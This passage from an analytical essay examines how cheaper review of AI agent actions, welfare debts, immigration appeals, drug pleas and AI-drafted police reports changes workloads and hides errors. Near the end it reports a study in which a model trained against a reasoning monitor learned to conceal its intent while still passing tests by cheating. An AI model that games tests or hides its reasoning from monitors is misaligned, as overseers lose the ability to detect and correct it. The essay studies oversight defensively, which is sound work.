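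Some of the errors had little to do with the quality of the research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question.

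The human judgments used as the standard are shaky too. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and the 77% figure comes from pairs chosen because the preference was clear. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. A reader of the *TASTE* summary on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that the models also had little chance to think and no web search.

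Models do much better at research when they can see results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave them eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design experiments, read the outcomes and try again. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert with less than half the computing power, although the estimate is imprecise. The poor scores on TASTE therefore suggest that models are less reliable when they must judge an idea without trying it, not that they lack research ability in general. A reviewer also has to judge without trying when a mistake would be too dangerous to test.

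### When a machine check is a rubber stamp

An AI reviewer, like a human one, is a rubber stamp if it approves bad items almost as often as good ones. By that test, auto mode's classifier is a real check, since in March it approved 99.6% of ordinary actions but only 17% of those in which an agent had overstepped. A model that scores near chance on TASTE would fail the test if a company used it to choose between safety proposals, however thoughtful its explanations sounded.

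A reviewer can also do well overall but poorly on one kind of item. The classifier might catch nearly every leaked password yet approve most deletions that follow a vague request to tidy up, and a single miss rate would not show the difference. Developers can find such gaps by measuring the catch rate separately for each kind of danger, but only for the kinds they have thought of.

A reviewer's catch rate also depends on its place in the pipeline. A second model that catches 90% of bad items on its own may catch none of those that a similar model has already approved, because the two can miss the same items. Testing the second model alone wouldn't reveal this, so a developer has to measure its catch rate on the first model's misses. That takes a large test. If the first model misses 10% of bad items, planting 1,000 would leave only about 100 for the second model to review.

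## Does cheaper review bring more to review?

An engineer who no longer has to answer permission prompts can use the time to start another agent. If many engineers do this, reducing the effort of checking will increase the number of actions that need checking. This is the third premise of the argument from the misdemeanor courts, and it is hard to test because a reviewer's workload can also grow for other reasons.

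Suppose a team receives 400 code changes a week and has 40 hours to review them, or six minutes each. The team adopts a tool that halves review time, and a month later it is reviewing 800 changes a week. It may be clearing a backlog. If 2,000 old changes were waiting, the extra capacity would clear them in five weeks and the workload would fall back to 400 a week. Or the growth may have an outside cause, such as a new coding agent that would have doubled the number of changes anyway. In that case, without the tool, reviewers would have had three minutes for each change instead of the six they needed.

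Faster review causes growth in the number of changes only if people submit more of them because review has become quick. Economists call this a rebound effect. In this example, it would use up all the time the tool saved.

Counting reviews before and after streamlining can't distinguish between these explanations. The growth in misdemeanor cases came mostly from outside the courts. New York's police chose to make more arrests, and national caseloads fell while pleas stayed quick. Two other government programs offer better evidence because each made a review step much easier on a known date.

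### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's welfare agency has long checked the income people report against their tax records. When the two didn't match, a compliance officer could look through the file and ask for more information. The agency reviewed about 20,000 of these cases a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment.

Robodebt is the popular name for the scheme that automated this work. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and went through several versions until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency now responsible for welfare payments. Benefits depend on what a person earns in each two-week period, but the tax office had yearly totals, so the system spread each total evenly over the year, a method called income averaging. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear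 to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks, even while on benefits. The system would treat the earnings assigned to those months as undeclared income and calculate a debt. An officer could have spotted the mistake by asking for payslips, but under Robodebt the recipient had to find them, sometimes years later.

By Christmas 2016 the agency was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. It used to do about that many reviews in a year. The Australian Government's response to the royal commission (a public inquiry) into the scheme lists the number of reviews in each phase: 220,439 before 2017, 681,292 in the version that began in early 2017, and 247,459 in the version that began in October 2018. The total is about 1.15 million, which even spread over four years is roughly 14 times the old rate.

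Some of this was a backlog from several years of old records, but nobody had planned to work through it by hand. The discrepancies became worth pursuing once a review cost almost nothing, so this is a clear case of cheaper review causing more of it. The government also hoped to save billions of dollars. Without that aim, the same software might only have made 20,000 reviews a year cheaper.

AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports that, under Robodebt, the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a settlement came to A$1.2 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, which presumably includes people who received false debts but never paid them. These numbers don't give a false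 alarm rate, because one person could face several reviews and some reviews found no debt.

Expanding the reviews would probably have produced more false alarms even with the same method. Officers had started with the most suspicious cases, so the share of cases with real overpayments was likely to fall as the agency worked down the list. Averaging made this worse by replacing a check of the facts with a guess. The royal commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by early 2017, and about four in five of the reviews came after that.

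### Faster immigration appeals

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Department of Justice, reviews the decisions of immigration judges, including deportation orders. People who lose before the board can appeal to a federal court of appeals. In February 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear the board's backlog of about 56,000 cases. Three members had normally decided each case, but from March a single member decided most asylum and deportation appeals and could uphold the judge's ruling without giving reasons.

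The board's output doubled almost immediately. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, describes the effect on the federal courts. People challenged a larger share of the board's decisions than before, because more of those decisions upheld deportation and over half came without an explanation. Most of the new cases went to two regional appeals courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Each court's caseload rose by more than 40%.

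The surge was still going in late 2005, when Huang's data end, although a surge from clearing a backlog should be temporary. The higher rate of appeals helped to sustain it. The board's faster review did not bring more cases to the board itself, but it created more work for the appeals courts, which had not become any faster. Congress had added no appeals court judgeships since 1990, but appeals had risen by almost half by 2008.

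Huang then asked whether the extra cases changed how the two courts handled their other cases. The study covers civil appeals unrelated to immigration, such as copyright and civil rights disputes. It compares the Second and Ninth Circuits with nine other regional courts that received far fewer immigration cases. This is a good design because immigration appeals skip the lower federal courts where civil cases begin, so the surge could hardly have changed the quality of the civil cases.

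During the surge, the two flooded courts reversed lower court decisions less often, while the rate elsewhere stayed fairly flat. The Second Circuit had also been reversing fewer decisions by early 1998, when five of its 13 seats were vacant. The Senate filled four of the seats later that year, and reversals rebounded. Changes in the law are unlikely to explain a drop and a recovery within about two years.

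Before this study, judges had disagreed about the effect of heavy caseloads. Richard Posner, an appeals judge, suggested in 1996 that overloaded courts were deferring more to the judges they review. A decade later he wrote that the courts had absorbed the increase in caseloads "relatively painlessly". Huang's results support Posner's earlier view. One plausible reason is that overturning a decision takes longer than upholding it, because the court has to explain what went wrong.

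The study is the best evidence in the court record that speeding up routine cases at one level can reduce scrutiny of unrelated cases at a higher one, but it doesn't show that the courts made more mistakes. A court with less time to study a case may be right to trust the lower court more, and forcing it to reverse more often could make its decisions worse. The data also don't identify individual judges or show how the change came about, and they leave out criminal cases.

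The Second Circuit eventually streamlined its review too. In October 2005 it stopped holding oral argument in most asylum and deportation appeals, although it had long offered argument in nearly every case.

The board is now going further than it did in 2002. In February 2026 the Department of Justice issued an interim rule that made it optional for the board to consider the merits of an appeal, partly to avoid adding to its backlog. The board would hear a case only if a majority of its members voted to accept it, according to the Texas Lawbook, a legal news site. A federal court struck down several parts of the rule, according to Sury's *New BIA Procedural Rules* (2026). But NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) lists a final version that keeps the interim rule with minor changes and takes effect on December 17, 2026. The final rule shortens the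 deadline for appealing deportation orders to ten days and requires the board to dismiss many appeals without considering the merits, according to EconoTimes' *US Cuts Deportation Appeal Deadline to 10 Days, Raising Fairness Concerns* (2026).

The immigration appeals board has too much to do. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the board received nearly 100,000 new appeals in the year to September 2025 and has only 15 members. If each member worked 2,000 hours a year and decided cases alone, they would have about 18 minutes per appeal. But advocates quoted in JURIST's *Justice Department’s rule on immigration appeals draws due process concerns* warn that people whose appeals the board dismisses may turn to the federal courts, as many did after 2002.

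The Department of Justice also defends the change by pointing out that few immigration appeals succeed. That argument has the same weakness as Claude Code's 97% approval rate, because a low success rate could mean that immigration judges rarely make mistakes or that the board rarely looks hard enough to find them.

### What gets reviewed once review is cheap

These cases suggest that a rebound is likely only when there is a supply of items held back by the effort of reviewing them and somebody benefits from sending them through. Australia had years of unexamined discrepancies and a government that wanted to recover money. Coding agents seem to meet both conditions, since developers have plenty of unfinished work and approving each command was slowing them down.

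However, more reviewing doesn't always mean more risk. If users who had turned permission checks off move to auto mode, the classifier has more commands to review, but the agents would have run those commands anyway. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode partly because tired engineers were turning permission checks off. This kind of growth is an improvement as long as false alarms stay low. Missed dangers increase only when streamlined review leads agents to do things they would not otherwise have done.

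There is some evidence that easier review brings more work to review. Anthropic reports that among business-plan customers who adopted auto mode, users ship about 25% more pull requests. The company says this is because agents can work longer without interruption. It also stopped charging most users for the classifier's computing, so the check requires neither their attention nor payment.

The 25% is a weak estimate of auto mode's effect. Customers chose whether to adopt it, and those who did may have been more enthusiastic about agents or preparing to start a large project. Anthropic doesn't say how it made the comparison. A pull request can also involve any number of commands, so the number of actions under review may have grown by more or less than 25%. The company could get a much better estimate by giving the new default to a random half of its users first and comparing the two groups.

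### More code and fewer comments

AI-written code has grown mostly because code became easier to write, rather than because of changes to review, and reviewers have had to cope with the increase. Bodkin and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on how they are coping.

The study covers 2,135 public code repositories and compares the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 through June 2026. The researchers counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. They excluded reviews by accounts they could identify as automated, and separately analyzed 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter.

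Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700. It rose by 202% for those with traceable AI use and by 132% for the rest. The second group may include AI users, because the study could detect AI only from traces such as automatic labels on a change, and many people use tools that leave none. The 132% therefore does not measure growth without AI, and the 17% of pull requests found to involve AI is a minimum.

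The share of ordinary changes that a person reviewed barely moved. For changes without detected AI use, it was 77% to 78% in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of contributors. So projects have not stopped reviewing changes, at least formally.

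The paper's monthly figures also help explain why comments per line of code have halved. The table combines changes with and without detected AI use and leaves out the 42 high-volume accounts.

| Changes that a person reviewed | January to March 2024 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average lines per change | 366 | 626 |
| Average comments per change | 1.45 | 1.14 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 |

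Comments per line fell mostly because changes became about 70% larger, though comments per change also fell by about a fifth. Reviewers wrote twice as many comments in 2026 as in 2024, on more than four times as much code. Some of the growth in both totals is because the study covers more active projects in 2026, but comments per line also fell by about half in the 332 repositories that were active throughout.

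This looks more like reviewers falling behind than giving up. The figures may also overstate the problem, because the line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody needs to read closely, and the comment counts leave out reviewers' summaries. Automated reviewers may have made some human comments unnecessary. Comments are also only a rough sign of attention, since someone can read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

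Review of the high-volume accounts fell much further. People reviewed roughly half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%. In projects that were active throughout, the review rate was 44% in June 2026, so part of the decline comes from new projects that review less. The researchers defined these accounts by volume alone and don't claim that AI wrote the changes. All the data come from open-source projects, which may review code very differently from the private teams at AI companies.

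### Lawsuits that become worth filing

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, predicts a similar flood in the courts in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*. Most legal problems never reach a judge, and one estimate is that Americans leave 120 million of them unresolved each year. Many people can't afford a lawyer, and others don't realize they have a claim. When Arbel told a chatbot that a landlord wanted a tenant to pay for mold repairs, it replied that this was normally the landlord's responsibility. That answer could be enough to turn a misfortune into a legal dispute, and the same software can then help write the complaint.

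Cheaper filing would help people with good claims, but also companies with bad ones. Firms that buy old consumer debts often don't sue over amounts below $500 or $1,000, because it isn't worth the cost. If AI makes these suits worthwhile, courts could receive many small, doubtful claims, much as Robodebt pursued discrepancies that officers had left alone.

Arbel concedes that lawsuits may increase less than expected. AI could mainly help people who already sue often, and the greater risk of a lawsuit could lead companies to obey the law or settle early. But he doubts that these effects would prevent a heavier load on judges. Courts have often responded to rising caseloads by adjusting what he calls "legal thermostats", such as filing fees and the standard a complaint must meet. If they did so again, people newly able to afford a lawsuit might find their rights reduced. Arbel would rather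 courts used AI to handle more cases without turning people away.

This is only a forecast, and it concerns the cost of filing cases, not reviewing them. It still matters for AI oversight because it shows that a high volume of cases can overwhelm reviewers even if they haven't streamlined anything. Refusing to automate review would not have kept the workload down, although automating it badly could repeat Australia's mistake.

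### How much growth would cancel the gain

Defenders of streamlining can accept that easier review leads to more to review, and still argue that the increase does no harm if the checks improve enough. The numbers on permission prompts support this argument.

The number of dangerous commands that get through is the number of commands, times the share that are dangerous, times the share of those that the reviewer misses. In Anthropic's experiment, people missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%. Suppose agents used to issue 10,000 commands, of which 1% were dangerous. People would have missed about 86 of those 100. If agents now issue 25% more commands and the same share are dangerous, the classifier would miss about 14 of 125. The number missed falls by 84%, from 86 to 14. The number of commands would have to grow nearly eightfold to cancel the gain.

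The calculation assumes that both miss rates apply to real work, which is doubtful. Developers might be more careful than the paid testers, and the classifier might do worse on real cases, of which it missed 17% in March. The table shows how much these assumptions matter, but its figures are rough because it mixes results from different tests.

| Assumption | Change in missed dangers with 25% more commands | Growth that would cancel the gain |
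|---|---|---|
| Miss rates from the experiment | 84% fewer | 7.9 times as many commands |
| Classifier misses 17% | 75% fewer | 5.1 times |
| Developers catch four times as many as the testers | 70% fewer | 4.1 times |
| Both of these | 53% fewer | 2.7 times |

Auto mode does better in every row if volume grows by only 25%, but that could change if a larger share of commands were dangerous. Agents that run for hours without interruption may attempt riskier tasks, and users who trust the classifier may write vaguer instructions. With the experiment's miss rates and 25% more commands, dangerous commands would have to become about six times as common to cancel the gain. That seems unlikely for the same kind of work, but it is possible if people start giving agents access to systems they had kept off limits. The calculation also treats all misses as equally harmful and leaves out the risk that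 one shared fault lets thousands of dangerous commands through at once.

Only growth caused by easier review should count against the classifier. If the commands are coming anyway, the classifier will miss far fewer of them than people answering prompts would. Growth of nearly eightfold may seem plausible, since Anthropic's engineers already merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But most of that increase would presumably have happened without auto mode, which Anthropic launched only in March 2026.

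The gain also applies only to the step that improved. Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro both use auto mode to produce finished pull requests that engineers then review. If engineers get 25% more pull requests and have the same number of hours to review them, each one gets 20% less time. Suppose they used to review 1,000 changes, 50 of which had a serious bug, and caught half of the bugs, missing 25. If they review 1,250 changes just as well, they will miss about 31, and if the rush lowers their catch rate to 40%, they will miss about 38. The classifier doesn't prevent this, because it checks whether commands are dangerous, not whether the code is correct.

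Nobody has measured how much a 20% cut in time lowers the catch rate in code review. Huang's study of appeals judges suggests that overloaded reviewers become less willing to object, but software engineers work very differently. Higher volume strains other late steps too. If researchers at Anthropic keep reading about 50 transcripts a week while the number of sessions grows by 25%, the share they read falls by 20%.

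A company can hire more reviewers, which the appeals courts could not do, or it can automate the next step as well. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says colleagues increasingly rely on models to understand their own work and adds, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Automating code review may be reasonable if the automated reviewer catches more bugs than hurried people do. But the experiment on permission prompts can't show whether it does, and each later step needs its own measurement.

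## How streamlining can hide mistakes

A team can measure how well a review step works only if it finds out about some of the step's mistakes. People often discover these mistakes through the slow, repetitive work that streamlining removes, so streamlining can keep the team from learning about them even when it makes the review more accurate.

### From a mistake to a correction

An error signal works only if someone or something detects the mistake, a record of it survives, and the record reaches a person who can change the system. Suppose an agent deletes a colleague's files. The colleague notices the loss, the transcript shows which command caused it, and a report goes to the developers of the classifier that allowed the command. If the colleague never opens the folder, nobody keeps the transcript, or a help desk restores the files without telling the developers, the classifier will probably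 allow the same command next time.

Streamlining can break any of these steps. Dropping a check means missing the problems it would have detected, and shortening it means missing some of them. Replacing even a careless human reviewer can let mistakes through, because an engineer who only glances at commands will occasionally notice a problem that no rule covers, such as an agent working in the wrong project.

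Batching approvals mostly damages the record of review. If an engineer sets a rule that approves every Python command instead of approving each one individually, the record shows one decision for thousands of commands, with no sign that anyone considered them. Similarly, if a developer fixes an agent's faulty code before submitting it, the finished change looks as if the agent got it right.

Automation can also keep records of blocked actions from reaching anyone. Auto mode interrupts the engineer only after it has blocked the agent repeatedly, so the engineer may never learn that the agent twice tried something dangerous.

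The share of mistakes that people can learn from is the detection rate times the recording rate times the rate at which records reach the right person. If a team detects 40% of its mistakes, records 80% of those and gets half of the records to the right person, it can learn from 16% of its mistakes. Suppose a new automated check doubles detection to 80%, but its reports go to a crowded dashboard where the right person sees one in ten. If the recording rate stays at 80%, the share falls to 6.4%. The new check may still be worth having if it blocks what it detects, but the team will learn from fewer of its mistakes.

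### The crime lab in Harris County

Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, detected mistakes in its drug cases but failed to deliver the findings reliably. Gross describes these cases in *Errors in Misdemeanor Adjudication*, using the National Registry of Exonerations, which he co-founded. The registry lists every known exoneration in the United States since 1989.

In a typical case, police searched a car, found something they took for an illegal drug, and arrested the driver or a passenger. The defendant pleaded guilty, usually at the first hearing, to get out of jail. Later, the local crime lab tested the substance and found that it wasn't an illegal drug.

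In most places nobody would have run that test. Prosecutors need a proper lab result for a trial, but a guilty plea makes the trial unnecessary. ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Busted* reports that the Houston lab still tested the evidence, though no law required it to. James Miller, who managed the lab's drug testing, gave priority to the 50 or so cases a year still pending. His staff tested samples from the thousands of others when they could, and some samples waited as long as four years.

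One of those samples belonged to Amy Albritton, an apartment manager from Louisiana. In August 2010, Houston police stopped her car and found a white crumb on the floor. A $2 street test for cocaine came back positive, but more than 80 other compounds can also produce a positive result. She pleaded guilty to a felony within 48 hours, spent 21 days in jail, and lost her job and the apartment that came with it.

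In February 2011 a chemist found that the crumb was not a drug and was possibly just food. The prosecutor had already filed a motion to destroy it, as was standard in closed cases, but it happened to survive because the remaining paperwork was such a low priority that nobody had finished it. If the office had been more efficient, it would have destroyed the proof that Albritton was innocent.

The lab had detected and recorded the mistake. For years it had also emailed the district attorney's office whenever its results didn't match the charge, but it is unclear whether anyone there followed up. In early 2014 a newspaper reporter who had noticed a series of unusual exonerations in Texas called Inger Chandler, the prosecutor in charge of re-examining doubtful convictions. Chandler asked the lab whether it had found problems, learned about the emails, and discovered hundreds of them in an inbox.

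Over the next year she found that her office had failed to correct 416 cases from January 2004 to June 2015, all of which had ended in guilty pleas. Some were ambiguous, because the substance was a different drug or weighed less than the amount charged. In 251 of the cases, the lab had found no controlled substance. The office wrote to Albritton in July 2014, but she had moved. She learned the result four and a half years after the test, when ProPublica's reporters phoned her in August 2015.

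The police were even less likely to find out. Labs rarely tell officers about false positives, so an officer whose street test was wrong would see a positive result followed by a guilty plea, as if the test had been right. Charles McClelland, Houston's former police chief, told ProPublica that he would have stopped all street testing if he had known about the errors. He said this in hindsight, but he had the power to stop the testing, and the information never reached him.

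In 2015, after she did receive the information, District Attorney Devon Anderson banned plea deals in drug possession cases until the lab had issued its report. Dismissals rose by 31%, mainly because the lab showed that defendants were not guilty. But under the rule, defendants who can't get out on bail typically wait three weeks in jail to see a judge.

In all 212 Houston police cases that ProPublica examined closely, the courts had wrongly accepted that the substance was illegal. Some people who work on exonerations object that many such defendants meant to possess drugs and were innocent only by accident. Of the 212 cases, 162 involved people with a history of drug offenses, but the other 50 did not.

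### Why few known errors prove little

By the end of 2017 the registry contained 2,145 exonerations, and only 85 were for misdemeanors. In 58 of those 85, the defendant had pleaded guilty in a drug case and a lab later found no illegal drugs. All but one of these 58 cases came from Harris County. The county has less than 2% of the American population but accounted for 57 of the 85 known misdemeanor exonerations, or two-thirds, while the rest of the country had 28 in 29 years.

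Houston's courts were probably not much worse than others. Gross attributes the difference to the fact that apparently no other place regularly tested drugs after a guilty plea. This may be a slight exaggeration. ProPublica cites a 2013 federal survey in which about 62% of crime labs did not test in such cases, which suggests that some of the others do, and their results could be sitting in inboxes too.

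The remaining drug case supports Gross's explanation, because it came from a second county that checked old guilty pleas and also found errors. In 2016 the district attorney in Multnomah County, Oregon, asked the police lab to test substances from those cases. The tests showed that five of the defendants were innocent, one of whom had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

Gross expects that similar testing everywhere would produce thousands more exonerations. Harris County also had 90 felony exonerations of the same kind, for a total of 147. If other counties had errors at the same rate per resident, there would be roughly 10,000 such cases nationwide. This very rough estimate may be too high, because Houston's police had stepped up drug arrests and street testing after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

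People still treat a lack of known errors as reassuring. Guilty pleas produce about 95% of felony convictions but only 11% of known felony exonerations outside drug cases. Taken at face value, these figures mean a conviction after a trial is more than 150 times as likely to end in exoneration as one after a plea. A Colorado judge wrote that he couldn't imagine that anywhere near 1 in 100 people who plead guilty are innocent.

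Gross replies that almost nobody checks. People who have pleaded guilty have fewer ways to reopen their cases and more trouble convincing anyone they are innocent. Lawyers also concentrate on clients with long sentences, which people plead guilty to avoid. Even the known misdemeanor cases mostly came to light by accident. In 71 of the 85, law enforcement agencies had gathered the decisive evidence for their own purposes, through means such as drug tests, police videos and investigations of corrupt officers.

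The Harris County results show that fast pleas hid real errors, but not what share of the pleas were wrong. To calculate that share, researchers would need the total number of guilty-plea cases the lab tested, which Gross did not have.

Appeals, the usual way to correct a court's mistakes, have the same problem. King and Heise, in *Misdemeanor Appeals*, estimate that state appellate courts review at most 8 of every 10,000 misdemeanor convictions and change the conviction or sentence in about 1. By comparison, between 1 in 45 and 1 in 17 people convicted of a felony file an appeal. The number of misdemeanor convictions is uncertain, but King and Heise deliberately used a low count, so the real share is probably smaller.

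The courts don't necessarily get 9,999 of every 10,000 cases right. Nor is the share of appeals that succeed, roughly one in eight, the error rate for all convictions, because the cases that reach an appeal are not typical. In the states with data, violent crimes and drunk driving made up a larger share of cases in appellate courts than in trial courts, and other driving offenses made up a much smaller share. People with minor convictions often have no lawyer to tell them about appeals, have given up many of their arguments by pleading guilty, and finish their sentences before a court could rule.

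The appeals that do happen may also give courts a skewed picture of their mistakes. King and Heise cite a study by Alisa Smith of one Florida county, where defendants appealed 30 of 9,578 convictions and prosecutors appealed 28 of 2,531 dismissals. Prosecutors were more than three times as likely to appeal an unfavorable result, and won six appeals to the defendants' two. The numbers are small, but a judge in that county would have heard more often about wrongly dismissing a case than wrongly convicting someone.

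### Selective labels and one-sided feedback

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the correct answer for a case, such as whether a substance was cocaine. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the answer. In most counties, a guilty plea has this effect because it makes the lab test unnecessary.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues describe the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A judge who releases a defendant can later see whether that person came back to court. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns whether they would have come back. Guessing from similar defendants who were released is risky, because the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the data.

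*Apple Tasting* (2000), by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, studies a learner that decides which apples to accept. Its feedback is one-sided because it finds out whether an apple is good only after accepting it, so it never learns which rejected apples were good. The paper's solution is for the learner to accept some apples it expects to be bad, to find out whether they are.

In AI oversight, feedback often comes from blocked actions. People look into these because a block interrupts their work, but they rarely look into approved ones. The table shows the result, using the invented figures for 1,000 commands from the earlier example of a reviewer with a 90% catch rate.

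| | Blocked, then examined | Approved, not examined |
|---|---|---|
| Bad command | 18 correct blocks (visible) | 2 misses (invisible) |
| Good command | 49 false alarms (visible) | 931 correct approvals (invisible) |

The team knows that it blocked 67 commands and that 18 of them were bad. It can't calculate the catch rate, because it doesn't know how many bad commands there were in total. The catch rate is 90% if the team missed 2 bad commands and 9% if it missed 182, and its records would look the same in both cases.

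The share of all commands that are bad is

P(bad) = P(blocked) × P(bad if blocked) + P(approved) × P(bad if approved)

The team knows every term except the last, which could in principle be anything from 0 to 1, so the base rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 95.1%. The top of that range is implausible, but the team can narrow it only by making an assumption about the approved commands or examining some of them.

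This becomes dangerous when the team uses the reviewer's visible errors to tune it. For example, the team might make the classifier more lenient after engineers complain about false alarms.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commands blocked | 67 | 30 |
| False alarms (visible) | 49 | 18 |
| Share of blocks that were justified (visible) | 27% | 40% |
| Misses (invisible) | 2 | 8 |

Every number the team can see has improved, but missed commands have quadrupled. The change might still be sensible if those commands are trivial. The team can't judge this because it doesn't know about the misses shown in the last row.

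Real feedback is rarely this one-sided, because people notice some misses. A colleague will complain about a deleted job, but a leaked password may cause no visible trouble for months. A team that relies on complaints will therefore get better at preventing obvious damage but may learn nothing about damage that is harder to see.

### The first draft of a police report

AI-written police reports show how a design choice can prevent anyone from counting mistakes. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that turns a camera's audio into a draft report. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, add anything the audio missed, and sign a statement that the report is accurate. Comparing the draft with the signed report would show how much officers change, and perhaps how often the AI gets things wrong.

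In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that this comparison was impossible because Draft One did not keep the original draft. The draft disappeared once an officer copied the text into another records system and closed the window. Axon left out the record partly because defense lawyers might ask for it. An Axon product manager said in a public discussion that this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

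The missing record matters because officers do overlook errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which experienced officers corrected reports containing planted mistakes. They missed many, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. These officers had no training in editing AI text and nothing at stake, so they may do better at work. But Fradella and White (2026) also conclude from the research in *AI is writing police reports* that errors can get past officers' review, and that the software doesn't save time.

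AGORA's *California SB 524* requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on October 10, 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, and it took effect in January 2026. Under the law, the official report must state that AI helped write it and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. Agencies must also record who used the AI and which footage it drew on, but they don't have to log each edit.

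When Newsom signed the law, EFF pointed out that Axon would have to change Draft One or leave officers to save the drafts themselves. Axon changed it, and the *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a setting that keeps the original draft but not later edited versions. The setting is off by default, which Axon says gives agencies time to update their policies. An agency outside California that never turns it on will still have no drafts to compare.

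Other states have chosen different rules. Utah requires a disclaimer and a statement that the author checked the report, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which also notes that Congress has passed no law specifically on AI police reports. Texas has emphasized public disclosure and due process, according to a four-state comparison by the research organization CNA (2026). New York's legislators were still weighing how much oversight to require at the end of November, according to *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence* (Wooten, 2026). Defense lawyers who see a disclaimer know to look closely at the report, but they need the draft to see what the officer changed.

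Even with the draft, corrections are hard to count because an officer may change a sentence to fix an error, add a detail, or improve the style. To make sure officers read the draft, some agencies also require them to change a minimum of 10% to 40% of the words, depending on the agency, before submitting. Moving words counts toward that minimum, so an officer can meet it by rearranging a few sentences and appear to have made many corrections. This makes the edits less reliable as evidence of review.

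Axon has been able to study the edits itself through a program that agencies can opt out of. According to Axon's *FAQ* (2025), a language model compares each draft with the submitted report and summarizes the changes after removing personal details. Axon uses the summaries to improve the product and can keep them for up to seven years. The summaries give useful information about errors to people who can fix the software, but they don't help a police chief who wants to know which officers approve drafts unread, or a defendant whose report contains a mistake.

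By default, Draft One cannot be used for felonies or for incidents that led to an arrest, although agencies can allow both. This reasonable precaution limits the harm from any one error, but it also means that many of the reports will concern minor incidents, which are less likely to go to trial, where errors could be exposed.

### When a penalty removes the evidence

Developers can also train a model in a way that suppresses an error signal. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and automated monitors check this reasoning for signs of misbehavior. These include shortcuts, which are ways to get a good grade without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

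In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on coding tasks and penalized it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

A team that counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have reported a great success. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that developers avoid training directly against what a model writes in its reasoning. Their experiment covered only coding tasks, so the effect may be stronger or weaker elsewhere. But the result is what one would expect, because the penalty discouraged mentioning shortcuts, and leaving out the mention is often easier than doing the task properly.

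Training a model until its monitor stops raising alerts can hide mistakes, and it is most tempting when there are more alerts than people can read. It would look efficient because reviewers really would have less work. Companies can create the same problem with people by judging a team on how few incidents it reports.

### What automated checks can record

Human review before automation often left no error signal either, because a click on "approve" doesn't record the reviewer's reasons, and a tired reviewer may have approved without any.

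An automated check can save the inputs to each decision, along with the result, the rule it applied and the software version. If someone later discovers that the classifier wrongly approved an upload, developers can search for every similar upload it approved. They can also rerun old cases through a new version of the classifier and examine those where the results differ. The Houston lab could recheck its old work because it had kept the physical evidence, but it needed years to get through its samples. Software can recheck a million stored commands much faster.

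Logs can also reveal behavior that would otherwise be hard to notice. Axon says Draft One's audit trail shows when the software blocks a report because of its incident type and the officer then changes the type to get around the block. A supervisor reading the finished report would have no reason to suspect this.

Complete logs also make the selective labels problem easier to handle. A bail judge may respond to a defendant's manner in court, which no database contains, but a classifier uses only inputs that a company can store. To check whether the approved commands were safe, the company can examine the exact inputs the classifier received. It still has to determine whether each approval was correct, because the log doesn't show which ones were wrong.

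Automation can greatly improve detection and recording, as long as the company keeps the logs and somebody has the job of reading them. Harris County had hundreds of accurate written notices and no one responsible for acting on them. Replaying old decisions can also miss mistakes, because two versions of a classifier that share a blind spot will agree on the commands they both get wrong, and those commands will never appear on the list of disagreements.

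## What serious review learns from routine review

The argument from the misdemeanor courts assumes that serious review makes use of mistakes found in routine work, but the court record offers little support for this. If serious review doesn't use them, hidden mistakes in routine work matter much less. Serious review could depend on routine review in three ways: small errors may warn of large ones, routine work may keep reviewers skilled, and a good record on routine tasks may justify giving an AI system more freedom. Any of these could be true without the others.

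### Small faults that spread

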